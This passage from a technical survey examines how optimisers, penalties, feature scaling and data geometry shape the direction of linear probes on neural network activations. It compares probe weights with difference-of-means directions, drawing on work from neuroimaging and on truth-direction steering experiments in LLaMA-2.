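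Wang and colleagues proved earlier that Adam ends up at the Euclidean max-margin direction if ε is positive. This seems to contradict the result above, but Adam may take a very long time to reach that direction because gradients must first become small compared with ε. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on 50 random examples in 50 dimensions for a million steps. With both ε = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 0, the probe approached the largest max-norm margin rather than the largest Euclidean one. They had chosen this dataset out of ten because its two max-margin directions differed the most, so the contrast would usually be weaker.

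In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) work out how long training takes to move from one direction to the other. They also assume separable examples, full-batch steps and the same condition on the averages, but they keep ε fixed at a small positive value. The step size shrinks as t^(−a), with 1/3 < a ≤ 1, and they assume that no direction is optimal for both norms.

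For a below 1, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)). With a = ½, reducing ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ delays this change by only about 27 percent. The direction of the weights changes much later. The number of steps needed to reach a Euclidean margin clearly above that of any max-norm solution grows as a power of 1/ε. For a = 1, the number of steps before the updates change also grows as a power of 1/ε, and the direction takes exponentially longer to change.

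The delay arises because the weight vector is already long when the updates change. Its length by then is of order log(1/ε), and turning it noticeably requires moving it a comparable distance. Under gradient descent, the distance travelled grows only with the logarithm of the summed step sizes, so that sum must reach a power of 1/ε before the direction changes much.

Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight simulated datasets with n = 64 and d = 128. For the smallest ε, 10⁻¹¹, they examined the probe once its updates differed from scaled gradients by only about 6 percent. At that point, on average, 83 percent of the gap in Euclidean margin between the best max-norm solution and the Euclidean optimum remained.

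Both of these results require shrinking steps, but many people train with a constant step size. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) analysed a continuous-time version of full-batch Adam with ε = 0. For a linear probe with a constant step size, their proof of convergence to the largest max-norm margin assumes that the direction of the gradient settles and that none of its coordinates tends to zero relative to the others. Together, these assumptions are demanding because they force all the weights to end up equal in absolute value. Whether the result holds without them is an open question. They also showed that in networks with three or more layers, a constant step size can make the final direction depend on the starting point.

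Baek, Song and Yun (2025) report in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that training on small batches can also change the limiting direction of Adam, though not that of gradient descent. Suppose that two examples have gradients of 1 and −0.9 for some weight. With the full batch, the average gradient is 0.05, and Adam divides it by its own size to get a step of 1. With one example at a time, the divisor is √v, the root of a running average of squared gradients. It is about 0.95, so the average step over both examples is about 0.05. Weights whose gradients have opposite signs on different examples therefore move much less than they would under sign updates.

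Baek and colleagues studied Adam with ε = 0, shrinking steps and one example per step, in a fixed cyclic order. They proved that it reaches the Euclidean max-margin direction if the loss tends to zero and, within each example, all coordinates have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). For general data, they analysed a simplified algorithm that approximates Adam when its running average of squared gradients covers a very long period. If its direction settles, this algorithm maximises a margin whose norm depends on the data. On 10 random examples in 50 dimensions, the analysis correctly predicted Adam's direction, which matched neither the Euclidean nor the max-norm solution. Signum, which uses only the sign of a running average of the gradient, gets arbitrarily close to the largest max-norm margin at any batch size if the average covers a long enough period.

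None of these theorems covers a probe trained with Adam on small batches, with a constant step size and the default ε. Fan and Szepesvári list both random batches and constant steps as open problems for their analysis. A researcher who knows only which optimiser was used cannot tell which separating direction such a probe has found.

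## How do penalties and feature scaling change the direction?

A ridge penalty gives logistic regression a single solution, but its direction depends on the penalty's strength. A very strong penalty gives the difference of means, and on separable data a very weak one gives the max-margin direction. Rescaling the features before fitting changes both directions. These choices matter little when activations vary about equally in far more directions than there are examples, but real activations rarely vary so evenly.

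### The ridge path

Ridge logistic regression minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where sᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b).

The penalty applies to w but not to the intercept b. Each λ above zero gives one best w, and as λ changes these solutions trace a curve, the regularisation path. At every point on it the derivative with respect to w is zero, so

λw = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ/(1 + exp(sᵢ)).

When λ is very large, w is close to zero and the probe gives every example nearly the same probability of being positive. The free intercept sets this probability to the share of positives, n₊/n. The factor 1/(1 + exp(sᵢ)) is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label, so it is n₋/n for a positive example and n₊/n for a negative one. Substituting these values gives

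λw ≈ (1/n)[(n₋/n)n₊μ₊ − (n₊/n)n₋μ₋] = (n₊n₋/n²)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The length of w shrinks to zero, but its direction approaches the difference of means, whatever the balance of the classes.

This result holds only if the intercept b is fitted without a penalty. If the software penalises b or leaves it out, the factor is ½ for every example and w becomes proportional to n₊μ₊ − n₋μ₋. With 75 positive and 25 negative examples, w is proportional to the difference of the means plus their midpoint. If all activations share a large average component, the probe may then point mostly along that component.

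As λ falls towards zero on separable data, the length R of w grows without limit. All weight vectors of length R have the same penalty, so the solution must have the lowest loss among them. If the largest possible margin is γ, the max-margin direction gives every example a signed score of at least Rγ, so its average loss is at most exp(−Rγ). A direction with a smaller margin γ′ gives some example a score of at most Rγ′, so its average loss is at least exp(−Rγ′)/(2n). However close γ′ is to γ, the second bound exceeds the first once R is large enough, so the direction of w approaches the max-margin direction. Because b is not penalized, this is the direction of the standard support vector machine, whereas gradient descent in effect counts b as part of the length.

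A small example shows how far the direction can turn along the path. The positive examples are at (1, 0) and (1, 4), and the negative ones are at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The difference of means is (2, 4). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are the closest points of the two classes. By symmetry, b is zero throughout.

| λ | w | Angle to max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
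| Very large | proportional to (1, 2) | 63° |
| 10 | (0.04, 0.08) | 61° |
| 1 | (0.30, 0.33) | 48° |
| 0.1 | (1.25, 0.57) | 24° |
| 0.01 | (2.87, 0.70) | 14° |
| 0.001 | (4.70, 0.79) | 9° |
| 0.000001 | (10.8, 0.95) | 5° |

Every probe in the table classifies all four examples correctly, so we can't use training accuracy to choose between values of λ. On other datasets, a strongly penalised probe may misclassify some training examples even though they are separable, because the difference of means doesn't always separate them.

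The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation changes the direction in the same way as dividing λ by four, because weights half as long then give the same scores. The same λ can therefore be a stronger penalty at one layer than at another.

The best place to stop may be partway along the path. Hastie (2006), in *Regularization Paths*, noted that such a point is often better than the max-margin endpoint. But Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, identified cases with two Gaussian classes in which least squares predicts better without a penalty than with one.

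### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty replaces (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ times the sum of the absolute weights. This changes the path at both large and small λ. Above a certain λ, all the weights are exactly zero. Just below it, only the weight for the coordinate in which the class means differ most is nonzero. The probe therefore starts along one axis, whereas the ridge path starts along the whole difference of means.

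As the L1 penalty shrinks toward zero, the probe's direction approaches the separating direction with the largest L1 margin. *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) proves this for the logistic and exponential losses. It also shows that boosting, which builds a classifier by repeatedly adding simple rules, approximately follows the path of L1-penalized solutions.

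In the four-point example, the class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 4 in the second. For λ between 1/3 and 1, the L1 probe uses only the second coordinate and points along (0, 1). In this range it gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0) a score of zero, so it does not separate the examples. Below 1/3 it uses both coordinates, and it turns towards (1, 0) as λ approaches zero. The direction turns by 90 degrees in total, compared with 63 degrees under the ridge penalty.

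With n examples, there is always an L1 max-margin solution with at most n nonzero weights, so a probe with 200 examples and 4,096 coordinates can set at least 3,896 weights to zero. Which weights stay nonzero depends on the axes. If we rotate all the activations, the ridge direction rotates with them, but the L1 direction generally does not. An L1 penalty is easiest to justify when each coordinate means something by itself, as a gene does in a tumour study, but a coordinate of an activation may not mean anything by itself.

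### Standardising the features

Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe. They subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, sⱼ, then fit weights w′ⱼ to the result. In the original units the weights are

wⱼ = w′ⱼ/sⱼ.

The ridge penalty on the standardised weights is therefore

Σ (w′ⱼ)² = Σ sⱼ²wⱼ².

After standardisation, the penalty on a weight for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 is 10,000 times the penalty on an equal weight, in the original units, for a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without standardisation, the two penalties would be equal. Standardising therefore shifts weight towards coordinates that vary little.

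With the positive example at (1, 2) and the negative one at (−1, −2), the ridge direction is (1, 2) for every λ. The features have standard deviations of 1 and 2, so standardising moves the examples to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe fitted to the standardised examples points along (1, 1). Converting its weights to the original units gives (1, ½), which has the direction (2, 1). The cosine similarity between (1, 2) and (2, 1) is 0.8. A researcher who forgets to convert the weights would report a third direction, (1, 1).

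Standardising also moves the strong-penalty end of the path. In the original units, the weights there are proportional to

(μ₊ − μ₋)ⱼ/sⱼ²,

which is the difference of means with each coordinate divided by its variance. The weak-penalty end becomes the direction with the largest margin when we measure the length of w by √(Σ sⱼ²wⱼ²).

Standardising is still useful because a few coordinates with very large variance could otherwise dominate the choice of λ, as Gao and colleagues point out. But it equalises the variance only along the existing axes. Highly correlated coordinates still vary together, so the variance can remain very uneven across other directions.

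### Defaults in software

Software defaults often determine the penalty and scaling. Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* multiplies the summed loss by its parameter C, which is 1 by default, so the default penalty is λ = 1/n in the formula above. It does not standardise the features. Its optional liblinear solver also penalises the intercept. The R package glmnet standardises the features and applies an L1 penalty by default, and it returns weights in the original units. Two researchers using different packages with default settings could therefore report quite different directions from the same activations and labels.

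In *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004) observed that users commonly left the cost parameter at its default, which was often the least restrictive setting. They argued that this choice can be critical, and derived an algorithm that computes the solution for every value of the parameter with about as much computation as fitting one model.

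### Tuning the penalty with RAPTOR

RAPTOR, a method by Gao and colleagues, chooses λ from the data. For each model, layer and concept, it standardises the activations and tries 100 penalties, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n. It starts with the strongest and switches to a weaker one only if accuracy on the validation examples improves, so it keeps the stronger penalty when two are tied. It then refits the probe on the training and validation examples together and converts the weights to the original units.

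When researchers choose the penalty by validation accuracy, that choice also sets the probe's direction. If a concept is easy to detect, many penalties may give the same accuracy, and the tie-breaking rule then determines which direction the researchers report.

To explain how λ affects the direction, Gao and colleagues analyse a simplified model. The activations are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the labels follow a logistic model with a true direction v. The numbers n and d grow in proportion to each other. The learned weight vector then splits into a part of length α along v and a perpendicular part of length σ, which comes from noise in the sample. Both depend on λ, n/d and the strength of the signal. The cosine similarity between the learned direction and the true one is

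α/√(α² + σ²).

Two probes trained on independent samples share the part along v, while their noise parts are nearly perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two probes is therefore about

α²/(α² + σ²),

the square of the first cosine. If α and σ are equal, each probe has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction, and the two probes have a cosine of 0.50 with each other. Each probe then classifies three quarters of new activations the same way as the true direction would. If α is twice σ, the cosines rise to 0.89 and 0.80.

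Using the formulas, one can estimate a probe's cosine with the true direction as the square root of its cosine with a probe trained on an independent sample. This works only if the two probes' errors are independent. If the positive examples in both samples share a misleading feature, such as the setting of a photograph, both probes can point in nearly the same wrong direction.

Gao and colleagues tested the model's prediction that accuracy depends mainly on n/d by varying n in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Predicted and actual accuracy had a median correlation of 0.90. The test is lenient, because each correlation covers only six sample sizes and the researchers report the value of λ that made the predicted ranking fit best.

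They also compared RAPTOR with a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, equivalent to scikit-learn's default, and with the difference of means. The accuracy figures below are averages over six language models and six datasets, using the layer with the highest validation accuracy. To measure stability, they trained each probe 20 times on three of the models, leaving out a random 20 percent of the examples each time. They averaged the absolute cosine between directions over all pairs of runs, then over layers. The table gives the median over the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

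| Method | Held-out accuracy | Median layer-average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 0.99 |

RAPTOR was steadier than the fixed penalty in 15 of the 18 combinations. Its accuracy advantage came from the harder datasets. In Llama-3.1-70B, it reached 79.0 percent on hate speech, compared with 72.6 percent for the fixed penalty, while both scored 99.9 percent on statements about cities.

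The difference of means was the steadiest method and the least accurate. The simplified model cannot explain this, because in that model accuracy and stability both rise with α/σ, so the steadier method should also be more accurate. A likely reason is that real activations do not have equal variance in every direction. The comparison also disadvantages the difference of means by setting its threshold halfway between the two means without tuning it.

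The stability figures are higher than independent samples would give, because any two runs share about 80 percent of their examples. For a method that simply averages over examples, the noise in two such runs has a correlation of about 0.8, and the cosine becomes

(α² + 0.8σ²)/(α² + σ²).

This is 0.8 even when α is zero and the direction is pure noise. The difference of means is an averaging method, so its 0.99 corresponds to about 0.95 for independent samples of the same size. Applied to the other two methods, the formula would turn RAPTOR's 0.90 into 0.50 and the fixed penalty's 0.81 into 0.05. Those two conversions are very rough, because the fixed penalty's average fell below 0.8 in five of the 18 combinations, which the formula does not allow. Still, they show that a cosine of 0.8 or 0.9 between overlapping samples is weak evidence of a stable direction.

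### When every example is a support vector

In very high dimensions, the max-margin direction can match the direction of the minimum-norm interpolating weights. With b = 0, these weights are w = XᵀK⁻¹y, as derived earlier, where K = XXᵀ is the Gram matrix, the table of dot products.

The max-margin solution requires signed scores of at least 1, and minimum-norm interpolation requires scores of exactly 1, so their directions can differ. Suppose there are two positive examples, at (1, 0) and (2, 1). The max-margin solution is (1, 0), which scores them 1 and 2. Minimum-norm interpolation requires both scores to equal 1, which gives (1, −1), 45 degrees away.

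The two solutions are the same if every example is a support vector. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2022), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, proved that this happens exactly when each entry of K⁻¹y has the same sign as the corresponding label. They also gave an equivalent test, which leaves out each example in turn, interpolates the others and scores the one left out. If all of these signed scores are below 1, every example is a support vector. In the two-point case, interpolating (1, 0) alone gives w = (1, 0), which gives (2, 1) a score of 2, so (2, 1) is not a support vector.

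With this test we can estimate how many dimensions it takes. Suppose that each activation has d independent normal coordinates with variance 1, and that the labels are unrelated to the activations. The squared length of an activation is about d, while the dot product of two different activations is typically about √d in size. For d = 4,096, these figures are 4,096 and 64. If n is much smaller than d, K is therefore close to d times the identity matrix, and the signed score of the example left out is approximately

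(1/d) Σ yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), summed over the other examples j.

The sum has about n terms, each with a standard deviation of √d, so the score has a standard deviation of about √(n/d). The largest of n such scores is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 if

d > 2n ln n.

Ardeshir and colleagues proved that this is the correct threshold for such Gaussian activations as n grows. In simulations with five other distributions, the change occurred at about the same threshold. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021) had earlier shown, with a larger constant, that d > 10n ln n + n − 1 is enough with probability at least 1 − 2/n, in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*.

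The threshold of 2n ln n dimensions is about 4,096 for n = 350 examples and about 13,800 for n = 1,000. Having more dimensions than examples is therefore enough for separation, but not for the two solutions to coincide.

The same approximation links both solutions to the difference of means. If K is close to d times the identity, K⁻¹ is close to the identity divided by d, and

w = XᵀK⁻¹y ≈ (1/d)Xᵀy = (1/d) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

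For balanced classes, this sum is n/2 times the difference of means. With random labels, the cosine between the interpolating direction and the difference of means is about √(1 − n/d). For d = 4,096, the cosine is about 0.99 with 100 examples, 0.98 with 200 and 0.87 with 1,000.

Both ends of the ridge path then point in nearly the same direction, so tuning λ barely changes the probe's direction. The choice of loss function also matters little. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that, with a suitable optimiser, the logistic, hinge and squared losses all lead to the same predictor once every example is a support vector. L1 penalties are an exception. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that the L1 versions of the two solutions coincide only in much higher dimensions, and their simulations do not rule out that the required dimension grows exponentially with n.

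The calculation assumed random labels, so this kind of agreement between logistic regression and the difference of means is not evidence about the concept. The same effect may also explain why the two methods agreed for the image probes described above only when there were very few examples.

### Uneven variance

The argument holds only if activations are nearly perpendicular to one another. If a few directions hold much of the variance, most pairs of activations have large positive or negative dot products, and K is no longer close to a multiple of the identity. A large mean activation has the same effect unless the researcher subtracts it first.

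Hsu and colleagues replace d with two effective dimensions. Let vⱼ be the variance along the j-th of d perpendicular, uncorrelated directions. Then

d₂ = (Σ vⱼ)²/Σ vⱼ² and d∞ = Σ vⱼ/max vⱼ.

Both d₂ and d∞ equal d when all the variances are equal, and otherwise d∞ is smaller. For activations built from independent coordinates without heavy tails, every example is very likely to be a support vector if d₂ is much larger than n and d∞ is much larger than n ln n.

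The second condition is strict because d∞ is one divided by the share of variance in the strongest direction. With 200 examples, n ln n is about 1,060, so no direction may hold more than a small fraction of 0.1 percent of the variance. If one of 4,096 directions has a variance of 400 and the others have a variance of 1, the strongest direction holds about 9 percent of the total, d₂ is 123 and d∞ is only 11.

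Muthukumar and colleagues simulated a milder imbalance, with 529 examples in 12,167 dimensions and extra variance in 23 directions. Nearly all the examples became support vectors only when those 23 directions together held about 1 percent of the variance or less. Hsu and colleagues also show a case with 32 examples and more than 32,000 sine and cosine features. Every example was a support vector when d₂ was 108. When the variance was more concentrated and d₂ was 3.2, only 18 were, and the max-margin and interpolating solutions visibly differed.

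The two solutions can also differ when the concept is strong. Wang and Thrampoulidis found that for two Gaussian classes, their condition for the solutions to match depends on the signal-to-noise ratio as well as the variances. This ratio rises with the distance between the class means and falls with the variance along the line between them.

These theorems do not directly cover language model activations, because the coordinates of an activation depend on one another. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to some dependent features, such as sines and cosines of the same input, but still restricts how the variance is distributed. The simplest results assume nearly equal variances, and the activations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* are far from this, with fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. If the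 number of effective dimensions is comparable to d₂, even 100 examples would be too many for Hsu and colleagues' guarantee to apply, and the penalty and scaling could still change the direction considerably.

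## Why would a probe differ from the difference of means even with unlimited data?

A probe's weights give the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while the difference of means is the direction in which activations move, on average, when the concept changes. The two differ when activations also vary for other reasons along directions that overlap with the concept's. More data make both estimates more precise but do not remove this difference.

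### Filters and patterns

The same problem arises in brain research, where a linear classifier trained on recordings from many electrodes or scanner locations can give a large weight to a part of the brain that isn't involved in the task. Many researchers had taken large weights as a sign of involvement. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why this can be wrong. They call the direction for reading a signal out of the measurements a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the measurements a pattern. A good filter is enough for a device that decodes a paralysed patient's brain activity, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

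Their simplest example has two channels. One records the signal s plus a heartbeat d, and the other records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The heartbeat channel gets as much weight as the signal channel, although it contains no signal. The pattern is (1, 0), because a change in s changes only x₁.

Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a sensor over an unaffected region to cancel noise. Someone who reads the weights as a map of the disease would wrongly include the unaffected region.

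### The ideal probe for Gaussian classes

Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ (here a table of variances and covariances, not a summation sign). Up to a constant, the log-density of an activation x in a class with mean μ is

−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

Subtracting the negative class's log-density from the positive class's cancels the quadratic term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which leaves

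log-odds = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant.

The best possible classifier is therefore a linear probe with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ overlap, so with unlimited data the logistic loss has a single minimum, and unpenalised logistic regression finds the weights Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). The mean activations of the two classes differ by μ₊ − μ₋. These two directions are the same only if multiplying by Σ does not change the direction of μ₊ − μ₋, for example when activations within each class vary equally in every direction.

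Take two coordinates and a concept that shifts activations along (1, 0), with class means at (½, 0) and (−½, 0). A distractor with variance 1, unrelated to the concept, moves activations along (1, 1), and each coordinate has independent noise with variance 0.01. The covariance within each class has 1.01 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, which gives

w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ≈ (50.2, −49.8).

This filter points almost exactly along (1, −1), about 45 degrees from the pattern. The second coordinate carries no information about the concept by itself, but it measures the distractor almost without noise, and the probe uses it to subtract the distractor from the first coordinate. A classifier that uses the direction (1, 0) is right 69 percent of the time, while the filter is right 99.98 percent.

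The angle between filter and pattern can be much larger than 45 degrees. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, their cosine similarity can be as low as 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.20 for κ = 100 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000. The cosine never reaches zero, because w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is always positive.

A coordinate without signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two Gaussian classes differ only in the first channel, but the ideal weights are proportional to (1, 2). The label has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel, 0.04 with the second, and 0.92 with the weighted combination.

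### Haufe's conversion from filter to pattern

To recover the pattern, Haufe and colleagues regress each coordinate of the activation on the probe's score. The slopes form the vector

a = Σw/Var(w·x),

where Σ is now the covariance of all activations, both classes together. Since the denominator is a single number, the direction is that of Σw. In the example above, including both classes raises the variance of the first coordinate to 1.26, and multiplying the filter by this covariance gives a multiple of (1, 0).

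They tested the conversion on simulated recordings with 64 channels, in which a distractor was six times as strong as the signal. Each of the 100 datasets had 1,000 measurements, far more than the number of weights. The weights of unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76. After conversion, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The raw weights were also large in a corner of the grid that contained no signal, and they were stable enough there across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

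Ridge helped because a strong penalty pulls the weights towards the difference of means. But Haufe and colleagues warn against relying on penalties to make weights interpretable. A sparse filter can extract a signal that appears in every channel, and a filter with many nonzero weights can extract a signal that appears in only one channel.

The simplest method in the simulation did as well as the conversion. It computes the covariance of each channel with the label, which for two classes is the difference of means multiplied by a constant.

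### Why the arbitrary part cancels on the training set

Haufe's conversion gives the same direction for every weight vector that scores each training example exactly at its label. Let Σ̂ be the covariance of the training activations and x̄ their average. For any weight vector w,

Σ̂w = average over i of (xᵢ − x̄)(w·(xᵢ − x̄)).

If every score equals its label, then w·(xᵢ − x̄) equals yᵢ minus the average label. The average label drops out, because the deviations xᵢ − x̄ sum to zero. This leaves

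Σ̂w = average over i of (xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ = (2n₊n₋/n²)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are now the averages of the training examples. The right-hand side does not contain w.

In the earlier three-coordinate example, the two training activations, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), differ only in the first coordinate. Multiplying the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −20) by Σ̂ therefore sets their other two weights to zero, so all three become (1, 0, 0).

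The result is weaker for a probe that separates the examples with unequal scores. The conversion still removes any part of w that is perpendicular to all the training activations, but it now gives more weight to examples with scores farther from zero. In the ridge-path example, one class has the points (1, 0) and (1, 4), the other has (−1, 0) and (−1, −4), and the difference of means points along (1, 2). The max-margin direction (1, 0) scores every point at +1 or −1, so it converts to (1, 2). The separator (1, 1) gives scores of 1, 5, −1 and −5, and it converts to (3, 10), 10 degrees away from (1, 2).

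Two researchers who used different optimisers can therefore convert their probes and get the same direction, or nearly the same one. They could also have got it without training a probe, by subtracting one class's average from the other's. Haufe and colleagues make this point about least squares, where the converted weights always equal the data's covariance with the label, even if the fit is imperfect. Because the agreement between converted probes follows from algebra, it is not evidence that the direction represents the concept. The direction is still affected by sampling noise in the two averages and by anything else that differs between the classes.

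When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ̂ has no inverse, so different filters can produce the same pattern.

Neuroimaging researchers still use the formula. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* retrains its support vector machines on the whole dataset and multiplies their weights by the covariance of the input features. The result would be the difference of means if every example were a support vector.

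Gjølbye and colleagues regress inputs on a model's output rather than the true labels, because regressing on the labels would describe the task instead of the model. On a training set that a probe fits exactly, the outputs equal the labels, so the two regressions are the same. To learn what a particular probe responds to, a researcher should compute Σw on activations from outside the training set, which don't need to be labeled. The arbitrary part of w no longer cancels out of Σw on these activations, but it affects the result only to the extent that they vary along it.

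### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, brought this argument into research on language models. They imagine a network that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. If true and false statements both vary in the unrelated feature, the logistic regression direction tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. Their version assumes separable data, so it concerns the max-margin direction. They suggest that non-perpendicular feature directions may be typical, since networks may represent more features than they have dimensions.

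Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference of means θ = μ₊ − μ₋ as the truth direction. It scores an activation x by θ·x when the statement comes from a different source than the training data, and by θᵀΣ⁻¹x when it comes from the same source, where Σ is the within-class covariance. The second score uses the filter to improve classification but keeps θ as the truth direction.

To compare the directions, Marks and Tegmark tried to use them to change whether two LLaMA-2 models labeled statements true or false. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and tested them on claims about what Spanish words mean. Each prompt contained two of these claims already labeled true or false, followed by a third for the model to label. While the model processed the third claim, they added the probe's direction to selected activations if the claim was false,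 or subtracted it if the claim was true.

An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change. An effect of 1 means it labelled false claims as true with the same confidence as claims that were true, or the reverse. Each cell gives the effect for logistic regression, then for the difference of means.

| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
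|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

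In the 13B model, the difference of means had the larger effect in all ten comparisons, usually by a wide margin. In the 70B model, it led in seven of ten, often narrowly. Logistic regression led in the other three, which involved turning true claims into false ones after training on cities, on cities with negations, or on likely text. The methods had very similar accuracy on the Spanish claims, so nobody could have used it to predict the gap in the 13B model.

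Some of that gap may come from the size of the intervention. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false activation gave the same probe score as the average true activation. The scaled difference of means is the full vector μ₊ − μ₋, while the scaled logistic regression direction is the projection of μ₊ − μ₋ onto the probe direction, which is shorter by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between them. If that cosine were 0.3, the added vector would be 30 percent as long as μ₊ − μ₋, and its component along μ₊ − μ₋ would be 9 percent as long. The experiment doesn't show how much a longer step would have helped.

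It also does not isolate the difference that would remain with unlimited data. The "larger than" set has 1,980 statements, 80 percent of them used for training, while activations in the 13B model have 5,120 coordinates. With so few examples, many directions may have fitted the labels, so part of the logistic direction may have been arbitrary, in addition to the tilt that comes from filtering.

The probes in the last row of the table were trained on texts that were not factual claims, with labels that recorded only whether the final token was likely. Their difference of means still had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, which is hard to explain if a large effect means that a direction represents truth. A direction for likelihood could have produced the effect, because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish claims, according to the 70B model's probabilities. Marks and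 Tegmark list the result as unexplained.

### Between the filter and the pattern

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, connect the two directions through an older statistical method. Their paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. For each unit direction v, they consider how well the score v·x predicts the label, measured by the squared correlation R², and how much activations vary along v, measured by the variance V. For balanced classes,

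R² × V = (v·(μ₊ − μ₋))²/4.

The right-hand side is largest when v points along μ₊ − μ₋. The difference of means therefore maximises predictivity times variance, while a least-squares probe maximises predictivity alone. These are the values for the two-coordinate example with the distractor along (1, 1):

| Direction | R² | V | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (1, −0.99) | **0.93** | 0.14 | 0.13 |
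| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.26 | **0.25** |
| Largest variance, (0.75, 0.66) | 0.07 | **2.14** | 0.14 |

Continuum regression, which Stone and Brooks proposed in 1990, maximises R² × V^γ, where γ sets how much variance counts. It gives the least-squares probe at γ = 0 and the difference of means at γ = 1. As γ grows without limit, it approaches the direction of largest variance, which does not depend on the labels. In the example, the direction turns as γ increases, from 45 degrees on one side of the concept to 41 degrees on the other, where it lies almost along the distractor.

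Fel and colleagues tested directions along this path on Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. In their 2,066 training images, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so a classifier could label them correctly from the background alone. They estimated a background direction from other images, in which each bird appeared on both backgrounds. Then they trained a bird classifier on the activations of a frozen image network, DINOv2, with a penalty for depending on that direction. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

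With γ = 0, that accuracy was about 61 percent for a linear classifier and 63 percent for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly with γ, stayed roughly level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. The nonlinear classifier's accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher near γ = 1.5 than at the difference of means. The difference of means was thus one of many directions that worked about equally well, and the paper prefers it partly because it has a simple formula.

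A filter is a poor choice for this purpose. If a classifier has weights r, a change in background that moves the activation along v changes the classifier's score by r·v, and making r perpendicular to the filter does not make r·v zero. In the two-coordinate example, r = (1, 1) is perpendicular to the filter (1, −1), but the score still changes by the full amount when the concept moves the activation along (1, 0).

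But the researchers estimated the directions from only 512 images with 384 coordinates each, which makes the estimate of Σ⁻¹ very noisy. The poor result at γ = 0 may be due partly to this noise and not only to the difference between filters and patterns. At γ = 1 the formula doesn't use Σ⁻¹, so it avoids this noise.

### Correlated concepts

The difference of means equals the concept's pattern only if nothing else differs on average between the classes. Suppose 80 percent of horse photographs show grass, compared with 20 percent of other photographs. If the network represents horses along (1, 0) and grass along (0, 1), the difference of means is (1, 0.6). That is 31 degrees from the horse direction, and adding more photographs with the same bias does not reduce the angle.

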